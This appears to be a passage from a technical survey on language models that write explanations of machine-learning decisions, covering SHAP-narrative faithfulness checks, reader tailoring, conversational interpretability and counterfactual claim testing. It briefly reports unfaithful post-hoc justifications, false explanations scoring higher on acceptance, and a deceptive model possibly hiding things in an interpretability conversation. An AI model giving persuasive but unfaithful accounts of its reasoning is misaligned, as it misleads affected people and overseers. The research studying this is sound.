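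The check depends on the language model that reads the narratives, so Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested that model too. They generated 60 narratives from SHAP tables with shuffled scores, and the check flagged all 60. It also flagged 8 of 60 narratives that team members had written by hand. Seven of the eight contained mistakes or wording too vague to determine a rank or sign, and one was a false alarm.

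The hand-written narratives had about 97% of the signs right, so people make sign errors too. Four language models scored between 96% and nearly 100%. A prompt that told the narrator to convey each feature's rank and sign improved rank accuracy by 13 to 19 percentage points over a minimal prompt.

In March 2026 He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, published an example with all three kinds of error. The target model predicts whether a student will pass, and the narrator has to explain the four features with the largest scores. Three of its statements conflict with the table:

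| Check | SHAP table | Narrative | Correct entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | How often the student goes out: 4 | 5 | 3 of 4 |
| Sign | Weekend drinking counts against the student | It counts in the student's favour | 3 of 4 |
| Rank | Going out and past failures have different places in the order | The two have swapped places | 2 of 4 |

Swapping two features counts as two errors because both end up in the wrong place, so rank accuracy tends to look worse than the other two figures. Value accuracy can look better than it should because He and Martens count an unstated value as correct, so a narrative without any numbers would score 100%.

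Some of these errors could do more harm than others. Reading 5 instead of 4 would matter little to a student, but a student who reads that weekend drinking helped has learned the opposite of what the scores show.

### Sending the narrative back

He and Martens used the check to correct narratives as well as to score them. After each check, the narrator receives a list of errors and rewrites the narrative. They compared five designs that differ in the feedback the narrator gets. The last column gives the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which started with 30 unfaithful narratives out of 100.

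| Design | Feedback to the narrator | Unfaithful narratives at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Which features contain errors, and of what kind | 3 |
| Critic | Instructions for correcting each error, summarised by a language model | 9 |
| Critic-Rule | The same instructions, produced by a fixed rule | 8 |
| Coherent | As in Critic, plus suggestions for making the text flow better | 28 |
| Coherent-Rule | As in Critic-Rule, plus the same kind of suggestions | 25 |

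The 100 narratives covered 20 cases from each of five datasets: student results, football awards, credit, diabetes and stroke. The other language models were GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Mistral Medium 3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. Claude with the Basic design did best of the 25 combinations. Its unfaithful narratives fell from 30 to 6 and then to 3, a 90% reduction over three rounds, counting the check on the original text as the first.

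Two features of the experiment make this figure look better than it should. He and Martens generated four batches of starting narratives and deliberately chose the worst, to leave room for improvement. They also measured success with the same check that had guided the revisions, so any error it missed would have stayed in the text without being counted.

Some of the remaining errors came from the language model reading the narratives, not from the narratives themselves. When a narrative called one feature's effect "slight" and another's "minor", the model had to guess which ranked higher. Having all five models read each narrative and vote reduced the number of Claude's narratives counted as unfaithful from 3 to 1. Voting did not help everywhere, because DeepSeek read the difficult cases best and the weaker models sometimes outvoted it.

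Claude could work out the correction from a list of errors alone, perhaps because the SHAP table was still in its prompt. DeepSeek needed more guidance, ending with 14 unfaithful narratives in the Basic design compared with 5 in the Critic design. Most models improved little after two revisions.

The two Coherent designs failed because of their extra component, a language model whose only task was to improve the flow of the text. Its prompt contained the narrative but not the scores. One credit narrative listed features in order of importance, which put a negative factor between two positive ones. The component flagged this as disjointed and proposed grouping the positive factors, which would have broken the ranking. In other cases it suggested reversing a feature's direction to make the text more sensible. These edits make a narrative read better, so a company that judged its letters by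 readability alone would probably keep them.

### Where the errors fall

Narrators make mistakes most often where the target model has learned an unexpected pattern. In one of He and Martens's cases, a lack of family support had raised a student's predicted chance of passing. The narrator wrote that it had lowered the chance, as most people would expect.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues produced this effect on purpose. They reversed every sign in the SHAP table before passing it to the narrator, which then had to explain, for instance, why scoring goals had hurt a football team's chances of an award. Depending on the language model, the narrators changed between 15% and 31% of the signs back, following common sense instead of the table. Their usual error rate would have changed back only about 4%.

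Van den Bulck and colleagues found the same pattern in November 2026 with real scores. They generated narratives for 400 unfavourable decisions in lending, employment and education. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 98.6% of the signs right and GPT-4.1 got 94.4%, but the small model GPT-4o-mini got 71.2%. In 86% of the sign errors, the narrative presented something that had helped the person as a reason for the decision against them. In the credit data, for example, a "critical" credit history had counted in the applicants' favour. GPT-4o-mini never correctly reported this value or two others that sounded bad but were favourable.

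If a model counts a critical credit history in an applicant's favour, an engineer would want to know, because it suggests a fault in the data or the model. A narrator that presents that history as an ordinary reason for refusal hides the fault and makes the letter more believable.

Such errors also affect some groups more than others. In data on Saudi employees, one to five years of experience always improved the outcome, but GPT-4o-mini described it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases. Women in the sample were twice as likely as men to have that much experience. As a result, GPT-4o-mini correctly described whether the most important feature helped or hurt for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Young employees had the same problem, and labelling them as older in the prompt did not help. The errors came from how the model described experience, so removing age or gender from the prompt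 would not have prevented them. Using a better language model would have, since neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor GPT-4.1 showed a significant gap of this kind.

Claude had a different problem, which the three accuracy figures don't measure. When it explained law school rejections, it often added that race and gender had played no role. This was true of the target model, but 38% of non-white applicants received the disclaimer, compared with 12% of white applicants. The letters had a limit of 250 words, and those with a disclaimer mentioned less than half as many of the applicant's other details as those without one.

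### What makes a narrative score well

A developer has to choose a target model, an attribution method, a language model and a prompt. In *From XAI to Stories*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) varied all four to see which matters most. They forecast one French household's weekly electricity use with four statistical models. For three of these models, they tested prompts with SHAP scores, with scores from LIME (a method that fits a simple model around a single case) and with no scores. GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-R1 then wrote 660 explanations, using up to eight prompting strategies. Two language models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for accuracy, helpfulness, and relevance to lay readers and to experts.

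The choice of language model mattered most by far, accounting for 20% to 50% of the variation in marks, depending on the criterion. DeepSeek-R1 came first overall, but it was also one of the two judges, so it marked its own output. Including attribution scores made a significant difference only to relevance for experts, where it accounted for 2% of the variation. SHAP and LIME did equally well.

Explanations written without attribution scores averaged 4.49 for accuracy, almost the same as the 4.53 for those based on SHAP, but this does not show that narrators can do without the scores. Accuracy here means that the text matches the information in the prompt. An explanation written without attribution scores can therefore pass by repeating the forecast and the input values correctly, even if its account of what drove the forecast is a guess. Guessing is also easy for household electricity use,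 because everyone knows that heating raises it in winter. The marks measure the quality of the text, and Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the explanations help anyone.

In their prompting tests, a plain instruction averaged 4.35, while generating several drafts and merging them averaged 4.44 but used seven times as many tokens. They also report that asking for step-by-step reasoning lowers quality, but the comparison is uneven because they left out DeepSeek-R1, the top scorer, which already reasons that way. The two step-by-step conditions scored 4.17 and 4.01, close to the average of about 4.10 that the other two language models scored across all strategies.

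Surprisingly, explanations of forecasts from SARIMAX received the lowest marks, even though statisticians can interpret this classical forecasting model directly from its coefficients. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that language models were trained on less text that explains such coefficients in everyday words, but they did not test this.

### Reasons that no table contains

A SHAP table shows that late payments raised the applicant's risk by 0.15, but not why late payments should raise anyone's risk. Narrators often supply a reason from general knowledge: "You paid late three times, which suggests that you have trouble managing your money." The late payments are in her application, but the explanation for them is a theory about her character that isn't in the target model.

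Many narrators add such causes because their instructions ask for them. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues told theirs to suggest possible reasons for each feature's effect. One resulting narrative included the claim that fouls had hurt a football team's chances because people dislike aggressive play. Zytek and colleagues would like future systems to do more of this. They suggest that if a model values a house more highly because it dates from 1930, the narrative could add that older houses in the area have better building materials. Such an idea could help an analyst who is looking for patterns in the market and can check it. But a refused loan applicant has no way to check a theory about her character, and European law entitles her to know the principles that the lender actually applied.

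Since no table can confirm an added cause, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to measure at least whether it was reasonable. They used perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Each p is the probability that the language model assigned to a word or part of a word, given the text before it. If every p were 1/10, the perplexity would be 10. "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy", so perplexity might be useful for detecting absurd claims.

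Perplexity worked as a check on isolated sentences. When the researchers rewrote 47 added causes by hand to make them unreasonable, it rose for all but five. It should also have risen sharply for the narratives generated from reversed SHAP tables, but it didn't, and for two of the four language models it fell. A language model that has to defend a false claim generates the most sensible argument available rather than the blunt opposite of the truth, so the resulting sentence reads as smoothly as a true one. He and Martens got equally uninformative results from perplexity in a pilot experiment and dropped it.

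A better measure would not solve the underlying problem. Even if a fact-checker confirmed that people who struggle with money pay late more often, that would not mean the lender's model used this fact to reach 0.60.

### When the table is wrong

The checks on rank, sign and value compare the narrative with the SHAP table, so they test its faithfulness to the target model only if the table describes that model correctly. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues state this as an assumption, as do He and Martens. In Pratama and Tseng's credit model, the attribution scores missed the influence of the earlier defaults, so a narrative could omit those defaults and still get 100% on all three measures.

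Shortening the table can also remove the reason for the decision. In a third of the student cases that Van den Bulck and colleagues examined, all three features in the prompt had lowered the predicted risk of failing, yet the decision was to send the student to remedial classes. The reason lay in the features that the program had cut or in the threshold, which was only a 10% risk of failing. Two of the narrators described the favourable features as problems, and students who had never failed a class read that they had "faced challenges in the past". The sign check catches that error, but a narrator that reported all three features correctly would have passed every check and still given the student no reason for the decision. To find out whether a reason is the real one, someone has to change the input and run the target model again.

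## Fitting the explanation to its reader

A narrative can report every score correctly and still be unhelpful to its reader. For example, an engineer could use "Delinquency count: +0.15 on predicted probability of default", but many applicants wouldn't know whether it was good or bad news. Tailoring means choosing the content, detail and wording of an explanation for one reader and purpose. To do this well, a developer needs some idea of how that reader will interpret a text.

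### A model of the reader

Harding and colleagues predicted an applicant's response to a letter with the rational speech act model. Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication*, built an explainer on the same model, which consists of three equations:

Literal listener: L₀(w | u) ∝ δ(u, w) P(w)

Speaker: S₁(u | w) ∝ L₀(w | u) P(u)

Pragmatic listener: L₁(w | u) ∝ S₁(u | w) P(w)

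u is a sentence the speaker could say, and w is a possible state of the world. δ(u, w) is 1 if u is true in w and 0 if it is false. P(w) is how likely the listener thought w was before hearing u, and P(u) is the speaker's general preference for some sentences, such as short ones. The sign ∝ means that the values still need rescaling to add up to 1. The literal listener only rules out the states in which the sentence would be false. The speaker favours sentences that would lead this listener to the truth. The pragmatic listener then considers which state would have led such a speaker to choose this sentence.

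Suppose the applicant thinks it equally likely that the lender refused her for her income alone, for her late payments alone, or for both. The lender, who is the speaker here, can write "Your income counted against you", "Your late payments counted against you" or "Both counted against you". If income was the only reason, only the first sentence is true, so the speaker uses it with probability 1. If both were reasons, all three sentences are true. A literal listener would reach the right answer every time from "Both" and half the time from either of the others. The speaker chooses in proportion to these rates, so it picks "Both" with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/4.

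An applicant who reads the first sentence therefore compares 1 with 1/4 and assigns an 80% probability to income being the only reason. If the late payments also counted, she is now fairly sure of something false, even though the sentence she read was true.

Teneggi and colleagues applied the model to software that classifies images. Their explanations are short lists of claims from a fixed vocabulary, each marked true or false, and the listener has to guess the classifier's output from the list without seeing the image. The score of an explanation u is:

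score(u) = log P(u | x) + α log P_L(ŷ | u)

The first term, fidelity, is how well u fits the image x. The second, utility, depends on the probability that the listener L names the classifier's output ŷ after reading u. The number α sets how much utility counts.

Suppose software finds a cloudy area (an opacity) on a patient's chest scan, and the cause is fluid. The patient reads one of three texts and has to guess whether the software found an opacity. The last four columns give the scores, using natural logarithms, and the highest score wins.

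| Text | Fidelity | Utility | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 3 | α = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical: "Interstitial pulmonary edema." | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.69 | −2.30 | −5.52 | −13.57 |
| Plain: "There is fluid in your lungs." | 0.3 | 0.7 | −1.20 | −1.56 | −2.27 | −4.06 |
| Plain but false: "A large tumour is clouding your lung." | 0.05 | 0.95 | −3.00 | −3.05 | −3.15 | −3.41 |

When α is 0, only fidelity counts, so the technical text scores highest. The plain text scores highest when α is between about 0.4 and just under 6, and the false text does above that. The false text leads the patient to guess correctly that the software found an opacity, but also to believe she has a tumour.

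Fidelity in this formula measures whether the explanation is true of the image, not whether it gives the classifier's reasons. Suppose the classifier had learned to detect opacities from a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves in the corner of its pictures. "There is fluid in your lungs" would still score well on fidelity, although the fluid had played no part in the decision. The speaker works from the classifier's internal representation of the image, so it can't reliably describe colours if that representation contains no colour information. But the representation can also contain information that the classifier doesn't use in its decision. Teneggi and colleagues acknowledge this difference and suggest that future versions count only concepts that are statistically important to the classifier's predictions.

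### Training the speaker and the listener

The speaker and the listener are both neural networks that start out knowing nothing about the task. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The speaker produces four candidate explanations for each image.
2. A program ranks them by fidelity and by how well the current listener guesses the classifier's output from them. Four candidates make six pairs, each with a better and a worse explanation.
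3. The speaker learns from these pairs by direct preference optimization, a method that makes the better text more probable relative to the worse one.
4. The updated speaker writes eight explanations per image, and the listener learns to guess the classifier's output from them.

For one pair, the third step minimises this quantity:

loss = −log σ( β log [S(u⁺) / S′(u⁺)] − β log [S(u⁻) / S′(u⁻)] )

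S is the new speaker, S′ is the speaker from the previous round, u⁺ is the better explanation and u⁻ is the worse one. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the speaker stays to its earlier version. The loss falls as S moves probability from u⁻ to u⁺. Since this step needs only a choice between two texts, real patients could rank the two explanations without describing what they want.

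The ranking in the second step uses a simpler sum, fidelity + α × P_L. Fidelity here is the share of claims that are correct, except that a correct "no" counts for only 0.4 of a correct "yes". With six claims and α at 0.2, the setting in the main experiments, replacing a correct "yes" with a falsehood lowers fidelity by 0.17. The total therefore rises only if the change increases the listener's chance of a right guess by more than 83 percentage points. Replacing a correct "no" lowers fidelity by 0.07, so the chance needs to rise by more than 33 points. In the chest X-ray experiments, explanations trained for utility contained more errors than those trained for fidelity alone, but for pictures of birds there was little difference.

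Listeners guessed the classifier's output far more often when utility counted:

| Images | Possible labels | Claims per explanation | Correct guesses, fidelity only | Correct guesses, fidelity and utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 200 | 6 | 13.5% | 52.8% |
| Everyday objects | 300 | 12 | 33.7% | 67.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | 4 | 84.6% | 98.7% |

The explanations also give some information about where the classifier is reliable. Listeners did better on labels the classifier usually got right, with a rank correlation of 0.58 for birds, compared with 0.25 when only fidelity counted. This doesn't show which features the classifier used.

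The speaker's success may come partly from repetition. Its explanations of different birds of one species resembled each other more than the human annotations of the same pictures did. Teneggi and colleagues suggest that using a constant explanation for each label is one way for speaker and listener to cooperate. Such an explanation conveys the label efficiently but gives little information about why this picture received it. By the same measure, a lender could achieve perfect utility by sending every refused applicant an identical sentence, because each would correctly infer a refusal. An applicant who already knows the decision needs help with what to do next, which Harding and colleagues' goodness formula measures.

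### Simulated patients and real readers

To imitate different readers, Teneggi and colleagues gave the listener a preferred mix of claims and made its guesses less certain the further an explanation was from that mix. For the X-rays, a simulated doctor preferred clinical findings and a simulated patient preferred everyday descriptions. The speaker learned both preferences from the ranked pairs alone, without reducing the listener's accuracy. The everyday vocabulary has fewer terms, and the speaker sometimes chose different facts for the patient instead of just rewording the doctor's version. No actual doctors or patients took part, so the experiment shows that the method can learn a preference but doesn't show that patients prefer everyday descriptions.

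Forty people did take part in a test with birds. They learned what five species looked like, then had to identify birds from lists of claims without seeing a picture. They did best overall with explanations that were trained for utility and limited to the head, colours and patterns, which the researchers expected most people to find easiest. The results varied a good deal between species:

| Species | Fidelity only | Fidelity and utility | Fidelity and utility, easy topics only |
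|---|---|---|---|
| American goldfinch | 6% | 52% | 79% |
| Wilson's warbler | 44% | 60% | 36% |

For the goldfinch, the explanation trained only for fidelity listed a short bill and a plain belly but didn't mention that the bird is yellow. The version limited to easy topics mentioned the black wings and forehead that distinguish the goldfinch from the warbler, which is also yellow. For the warbler, the useful clue was the bill, which that version wasn't allowed to mention.

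Given the same type of explanation, the simulated listener had identified the goldfinch every time, while people reached 52%. A network trained alongside the speaker is therefore a poor substitute for a person. The human results may also be inflated, because Teneggi and colleagues chose the five species partly for how well the simulated listeners recognised them.

### Describing the reader in a prompt

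With a general-purpose language model, a developer can skip this training and describe the reader in the prompt. *ProfileXAI* (Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) does this for three profiles: a machine learning engineer, an expert in the field and a lay person. The system runs SHAP, LIME and Anchor, which looks for a short rule that is enough to determine the prediction, such as "more than two late payments". For each case, it picks one of the three methods by numerical criteria, and a language model writes up the result with background from medical articles. The engineer gets raw outputs and performance figures, the expert gets the vocabulary of the field, and the lay person gets everyday language with examples. The criteria for picking a method don't include the profile, so all three readers should receive the same reasons in different words.

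Corrales and colleagues tested the system on heart disease and thyroid cancer data, but a language model filled in the satisfaction questionnaire in place of readers. Its average marks for each profile and method fell between 3.5 and 4.1 out of 5. The results can't show whether the profiles helped, because the marks were so close together and there was no untailored text for comparison. SHAP got the highest marks even though LIME's scores followed the target models more closely. The accuracy tests covered only the methods' scores, not the finished texts.

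Swamy, Romano and colleagues (2024), in *iLLuMinaTE*, put theories of explanation into the prompt instead of a profile. Their target model uses a student's first five weeks of activity in an online course to predict whether the student will pass. One prompt has a language model select reasons from the attribution scores, and a second has it turn them into short feedback that follows Grice's maxims. The first prompt has eight versions. One, based on the psychologist Denis Hilton's account of explanation as conversation, instructs the model to leave out causes the student already knows. Another instructs it to favor causes that are unusual, recent and within the student's control.

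The first instruction makes the language model guess what the student knows, because the prompt contains no record of it. Under the second, the explanation leaves out the main reason for the prediction if the feature that weighed most is one the student can't control.

Simply asking for a contrastive explanation caused a different problem, which was that the language models often went beyond the evidence they were given. When they worked from LIME scores, only 45% of their explanations relied solely on those scores, as judged by GPT-4o, which had agreed closely with human annotators. The figure rose to 98.5% when the models first rephrased the question to bring out the alternative outcome. Miller's finding that people want contrastive explanations is therefore not enough to write a good prompt, because a model may add unsupported material to supply a contrast if the alternative isn't clear.

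Swamy and colleagues showed explanations to 114 university students, who were told to treat the predictions as their own results. The students preferred an iLLuMinaTE text to a standard explanation 89.5% of the time. But picking at random would have produced 75%, because each choice offered three iLLuMinaTE texts and one standard explanation. The students rated all the theories about equally, which suggests that they liked readable advice more than any particular theory. Swamy and colleagues also report simulated performance gains of 13.5% to 20.7%. They altered student records to match the actions that participants chose, then used a model to predict the results.

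### Adjusting to the reader's reactions

A fixed profile doesn't allow for a tired expert or one who hates long paragraphs. Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Prompt*, built a system that updates its picture of the reader. It explains work plans for robots and people on a building site or a farm. The system estimates the reader's attention and understanding, which it can't observe directly, and chooses the level of detail, tone and format with the highest expected value:

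value = 5 + 15 κ r^0.88

Here r is the estimated share of explanations in this style that similar readers have accepted. The factor κ is 1 if the style suits the reader's current state, 0.75 if it partly does and 0.5 if it doesn't. To estimate r, the system adds one to the number of acceptances and one to the number of rejections, so that a few early reactions don't affect the estimate too much.

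In one scenario, AI experts have accepted paragraph explanations 29 times and rejected them 8 times, which gives an r of 0.77 and, if κ is 1, a value of 16.9. When the totals later reach 34 acceptances and 57 rejections, the value drops to 11.3 and the system switches to a step-by-step list. When it then predicts that an expert is tired after a long day, it shortens the text and uses bullet points. Vázquez and colleagues assumed that software for predicting a reader's attention would be available and did not build it.

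The formula rewards an explanation for being accepted, not for being understood or accurate. The harm this can do is limited while the system chooses only the detail, tone and format. If it could also choose the reasons, it would learn to give whichever ones readers accepted, and Kim's "hypnotizing explanation" would receive a high value.

Naming an audience in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the explanation will suit that audience. Five computer scientists read 72 of these explanations and guessed whether each was for AI experts, for experts in finance or administration, or for lay people. They were right 49.8% of the time for the building site and 62.4% for the farm, compared with 33% by chance. Texts for lay people were the hardest to recognise, at 36.7% and 23.3%. Vázquez and colleagues suspect that technical terms from the plans, such as "Pareto optimality", made these texts seem meant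 for AI experts. With only five raters, the percentages are rough estimates. None of the raters was a lay reader, and lay readers might have found the texts clear.

Readers also didn't always interpret the settings as intended. In a separate survey of 32 people, 19 read a building site explanation that the prompt had requested "in high detail", and 12 of those 19 called it a summary. All 32 then chose their own settings and received a new version. Of the 13 lay people, six rated the level of detail higher than before and six rated it lower, so giving people the setting they asked for didn't reliably satisfy them.

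### Letting the reader ask

Conversation removes some of the guesswork, because the reader can say what she doesn't understand. In 2022, Dylan Slack and colleagues introduced TalkToModel, a system that answers typed questions about a target model. Its language model translates each question into a command, and ordinary software runs the command on the target model, so the figures in the answer don't come from the language model. Corrales and colleagues report that most of the clinicians and machine learning professionals who tried TalkToModel preferred it to a conventional dashboard.

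Such a system has to work out what kind of answer each question needs. In 2020 Vera Liao and colleagues published the XAI Question Bank, a collection of questions that people ask about AI systems, sorted by type. Applied to the loan, its main types look like this:

| Type | Question | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How | "How does the software judge applications in general?" | Feature scores averaged over many applicants |
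| Why | "Why did you refuse me?" | The scores for her application |
| Why not | "Why didn't you approve me, when you approved my colleague?" | A comparison of the two applications |
| What if | "What if I earned 2,000 more?" | Rerunning her application with that change |
| How to be that | "What would get me approved?" | A counterfactual |
| How to still be this | "How much could my income fall before you would refuse me?" (from an approved borrower) | The range of incomes that leaves the decision unchanged |
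| Performance | "How often is the software wrong?" | Error rates on past loans |
| Input | "Whose records did it learn from?" | A description of the training data |

A language model with only a SHAP table in its prompt can explain why a decision was made. If the user asks "What if I earned 2,000 more?", it has no way to work out the answer, but it may well produce a fluent reply anyway. A conversational explainer therefore needs to be able to run the model that made the decision, and to tell the user when it can't answer a question.

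Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose agentic interpretability, in which a language model helps people understand the model itself over a conversation of several turns. The model takes the initiative, for example by offering a clarification the user didn't request, and it keeps track of what she knows and where she is confused. It might simply remember that she has never heard of gravitational waves, or it might keep an organised record of her knowledge.

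The researchers compare the AI to a good teacher. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky held that people learn most from tasks slightly beyond what they could manage alone. A chess model with data showing that a player understood sacrifices but struggled with positional play could set puzzles at that level and introduce an idea that no human player had discovered. To check whether the teaching worked, the researchers would ask the player to predict how the model would evaluate new positions, which is a test of simulatability. The paper is an argument for a research programme, and its examples are hypothetical.

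Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models lack information about the causes of their own behaviour, and that a deceptive model could use the conversation to hide something. For high-stakes safety work, they recommend methods that examine a model's internals. They also warn that a model's representation of its user may change its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways.

Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues objected in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (January 2026) that the user's questions become part of the procedure that produces the explanation. The result depends on how the conversation goes, which makes it hard to reproduce or compare with another. Two applicants with identical files could get different explanations of the same decision. One might ask about her income, get a clear answer and log off without learning that her late payments counted, while the other asks about her payments first. Xuan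 and colleagues found with charts that people tend to keep their first reading, so even the order of the questions could matter.

Kim and colleagues had already conceded that reproducibility is a problem. They suggest that the model write a report at the end, like the minutes of a meeting, for people to compare and criticise. But a report by the same model would repeat any mistake from the conversation. Where a system like TalkToModel produces a log of commands, the log is better evidence, because a regulator who can't repeat the conversation can still repeat every calculation in it. A model that explains its own answers in free text leaves no such log. A lender that has to disclose the principles it applied would also need to state the main reasons at the start, whether or not the applicant asks.

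### Choosing true content or changing it

Leaving out a reason the reader doesn't need is different from substituting another. A lender might send a broker only "Income and arrears" and the applicant a full letter, and both can be true. But if it told the broker that the late payments counted and the applicant that they didn't, one explanation would be false, however well it suited its reader. A simple test of a tailored system is therefore to collect all the versions it produces for one decision and look for contradictions. The check on rank, sign and value could also compare each version with the same table of scores.

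An explanation that gives only some of the reasons for a decision can mislead even when everything in it is true, as with the applicant who was 80% sure that income was the only reason. A few more words often prevent this, such as "Your income was the main reason, but not the only one."

A system is more likely to alter an explanation's content when it learns from readers' reactions. A false text can score higher than a true one on acceptance, preference or ease of guessing, as the sentence about the tumour did at a high α. Knowing a reader well also makes it easier to persuade her. It is probably safest to settle the reasons first and let the reader's profile affect only the wording, but this is hard when one language model makes the decision, picks the evidence and writes the explanation.

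### Explaining in another language

An explanation may need to be in a different language from the text the model classified. For example, a bank's customer writes in Hindi, a model classifies the message, and an analyst who reads only English wants to know why. *Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether asking for the explanation in English affects anything besides its wording.

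Two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, read texts in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. They judged whether one sentence followed from another, whether a passage supported a claim, or whether a post was hate speech. Each answer contained a label, the words that supported it, quoted in the original language, and a short explanation. The only difference between the two conditions was whether the prompt asked for the explanation in the original language or in English.

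The researchers then masked the quoted words and ran the model again. If the label changed, the model had needed those words. The share of cases in which this happens is called comprehensiveness, and these are four of the results:

| Task and language | Model | Explanation in the same language | Explanation in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking claims, Hindi | Qwen | 57.9% | 10.1% |
| Does one sentence follow from another, Hindi | Qwen | 71.9% | 46.1% |
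| Hate speech, Chinese | Llama | 88.4% | 67.6% |
| Hate speech, Arabic | Llama | 79.3% | 77.9% |

Comprehensiveness was lower with English explanations in all 24 combinations of task, language and model, and the difference was statistically significant in 19. The first row of the table shows the largest relative drop, by a factor of 5.7, and the last row shows the smallest. Label accuracy stayed within one percentage point, so the models' understanding of the texts was no worse.

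In one example, a Hindi text says that it was raining, so a woman took an umbrella and left the house. The task was to decide whether the text implies that she used the umbrella because of the rain. The model's Hindi explanation quoted both the rain and the umbrella, and masking them changed its answer. Its English explanation still read well, but it quoted only the rain, and masking that didn't change the answer. In a Chinese example of hate speech, the model quoted the slur when it explained in Chinese, but when it explained in English it left out the slur and quoted more general hostility.

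A reader would often not notice the loss. In 12 of 16 combinations in the first two tasks, the quoted words matched human-marked evidence more closely when the explanations were in English. For hate speech, the match improved in only 4 of 8.

The language requested for an explanation can affect even a quotation that the model writes first, because the prompt specifies the language before the model writes anything. Asking for the explanation before the quotation made no significant difference. The effect also did not depend on the exact wording of the prompt. For the Hindi sentences in the second row of the table, the gap was about eight times the variation between five paraphrases.

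When Banerjee and colleagues instead masked everything except the quoted words, the label stayed the same more often with English explanations, again in all 24 combinations. Researchers normally count that in an explanation's favour, so this result appears to conflict with the first. Banerjee and colleagues argue that the two results together indicate justification after the fact, in which the quoted words would support the label on their own but the model could have reached it from other words. This interpretation is reasonable, but it means that the evidence for a loss of faithfulness comes from the first masking test.

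Both models are small, and the texts were machine-translated from English, so the effect could be larger or smaller for a bigger model reading messages originally written in Hindi. Banerjee and colleagues recommend testing explanations in the language of the input and treating the English version as a summary for communication, not a record of the decision. A bank could also have the model explain its decision in Hindi and then translate the explanation for the analyst. This would prevent the instruction to write in English from affecting which evidence the model chooses, but the experiments did not test it.

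## Testing an explanation against the model it describes

Comparing a narrative with a SHAP table, as He and Martens did, won't reveal errors in the table itself. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) test the explanation against the target model instead. (They are a different team from the one that proposed agentic interpretability.) In agentic explainable AI (XAI), a language model chooses explanation tools, runs them and writes up the results. The new method, FAX, treats that text as a draft whose claims may be false.

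### Testing a draft claim by claim

Kim and colleagues mostly applied FAX to models that play Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. One of their examples is a draft that claims: "The agent chose to make a stone pickaxe because it prioritized gathering iron." Players need a stone pickaxe to mine iron, so the claim sounds reasonable whether or not iron affected the decision. FAX checks it in five steps:

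1. The language model splits the draft into claims small enough to test, such as this one.
2. It traces the evidence for each claim. A claim needs a test if it rests only on SHAP scores or on general knowledge of the game. It also needs one if it conflicts with the current situation, for instance by calling a resource missing when the player has it.
3. It plans up to three tests per claim, preferably ones that the claim could fail. If the model makes the pickaxe to get iron, removing the iron from the game should change its action.
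4. Software makes the edit and runs the target model. If the model still makes the pickaxe, the claim counts as refuted. If the action changes as predicted, the claim counts as corroborated, and if the edit was invalid or the result unclear, it counts as inconclusive.
5. The language model writes the final text. It keeps corroborated claims, rewrites or drops refuted ones, and omits inconclusive ones or marks them as uncertain.

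For the refused loan, FAX would test "Your late payments counted against you" by clearing the late payments and running the credit model again.

FAX tests a claim only with tools that edit the input or search for counterfactuals. Kim and colleagues call these tools inherently faithful because running the target model directly shows whether their results are true. For example, removing the iron from the input and running the model shows whether "Without the iron, the model still makes the pickaxe" is true. A SHAP score of 0.20 is an average over many partly imaginary inputs, so no single run can confirm it. FAX therefore uses SHAP to suggest claims but not to confirm them.

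The label covers only the result of a test. If removing the iron changed nothing, we might infer that iron played no part, but that inference can be wrong.

### Whether the predicted behaviour occurs

To measure faithfulness, Kim and colleagues trained three models to play Crafter with different aims. Diamond Seeker earned rewards for progress towards diamonds and Item Hoarder for a large inventory, while Pacifist lost points for attacking monsters. Their benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with a model, a game situation and a question such as "Why does the model craft a pickaxe instead of a sword?" General knowledge of the game is little help in answering, because the three models can act differently in the same situation, or act alike for different reasons.

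A language model reads each explanation and derives five predictions from it. Each prediction specifies an edit to the situation and the exact action the game-playing model should then take. Software makes the edit and runs the game-playing model, and the faithfulness score is the share of correct predictions. The language model also rates the explanation for informativeness and fluency.

| Source of the explanation | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Fluency |
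|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Raw outputs of the explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Language model choosing its own tools | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| FAX without the tests | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Fluency is almost useless as a sign of faithfulness here. Giving the language model tools barely helped until it also had to test its claims. The tests raised total token use from about 14,900 to 38,700 per question.

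To check whether a second look would have been enough, Kim and colleagues had the language model reflect on the same drafts and rewrite them without testing anything. These versions scored 0.18, the same as the unrevised drafts, while FAX scored 0.40 in that round of marking. Rewriting can still make a text more appealing. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation* (2025), a language model repeatedly refined SHAP-based advice about rice fields. Ratings from crop scientists and from language models rose by 30% to 33% over three or four rounds, then fell. Those ratings covered qualities such as clarity and practicality, not whether the target model behaved as described.

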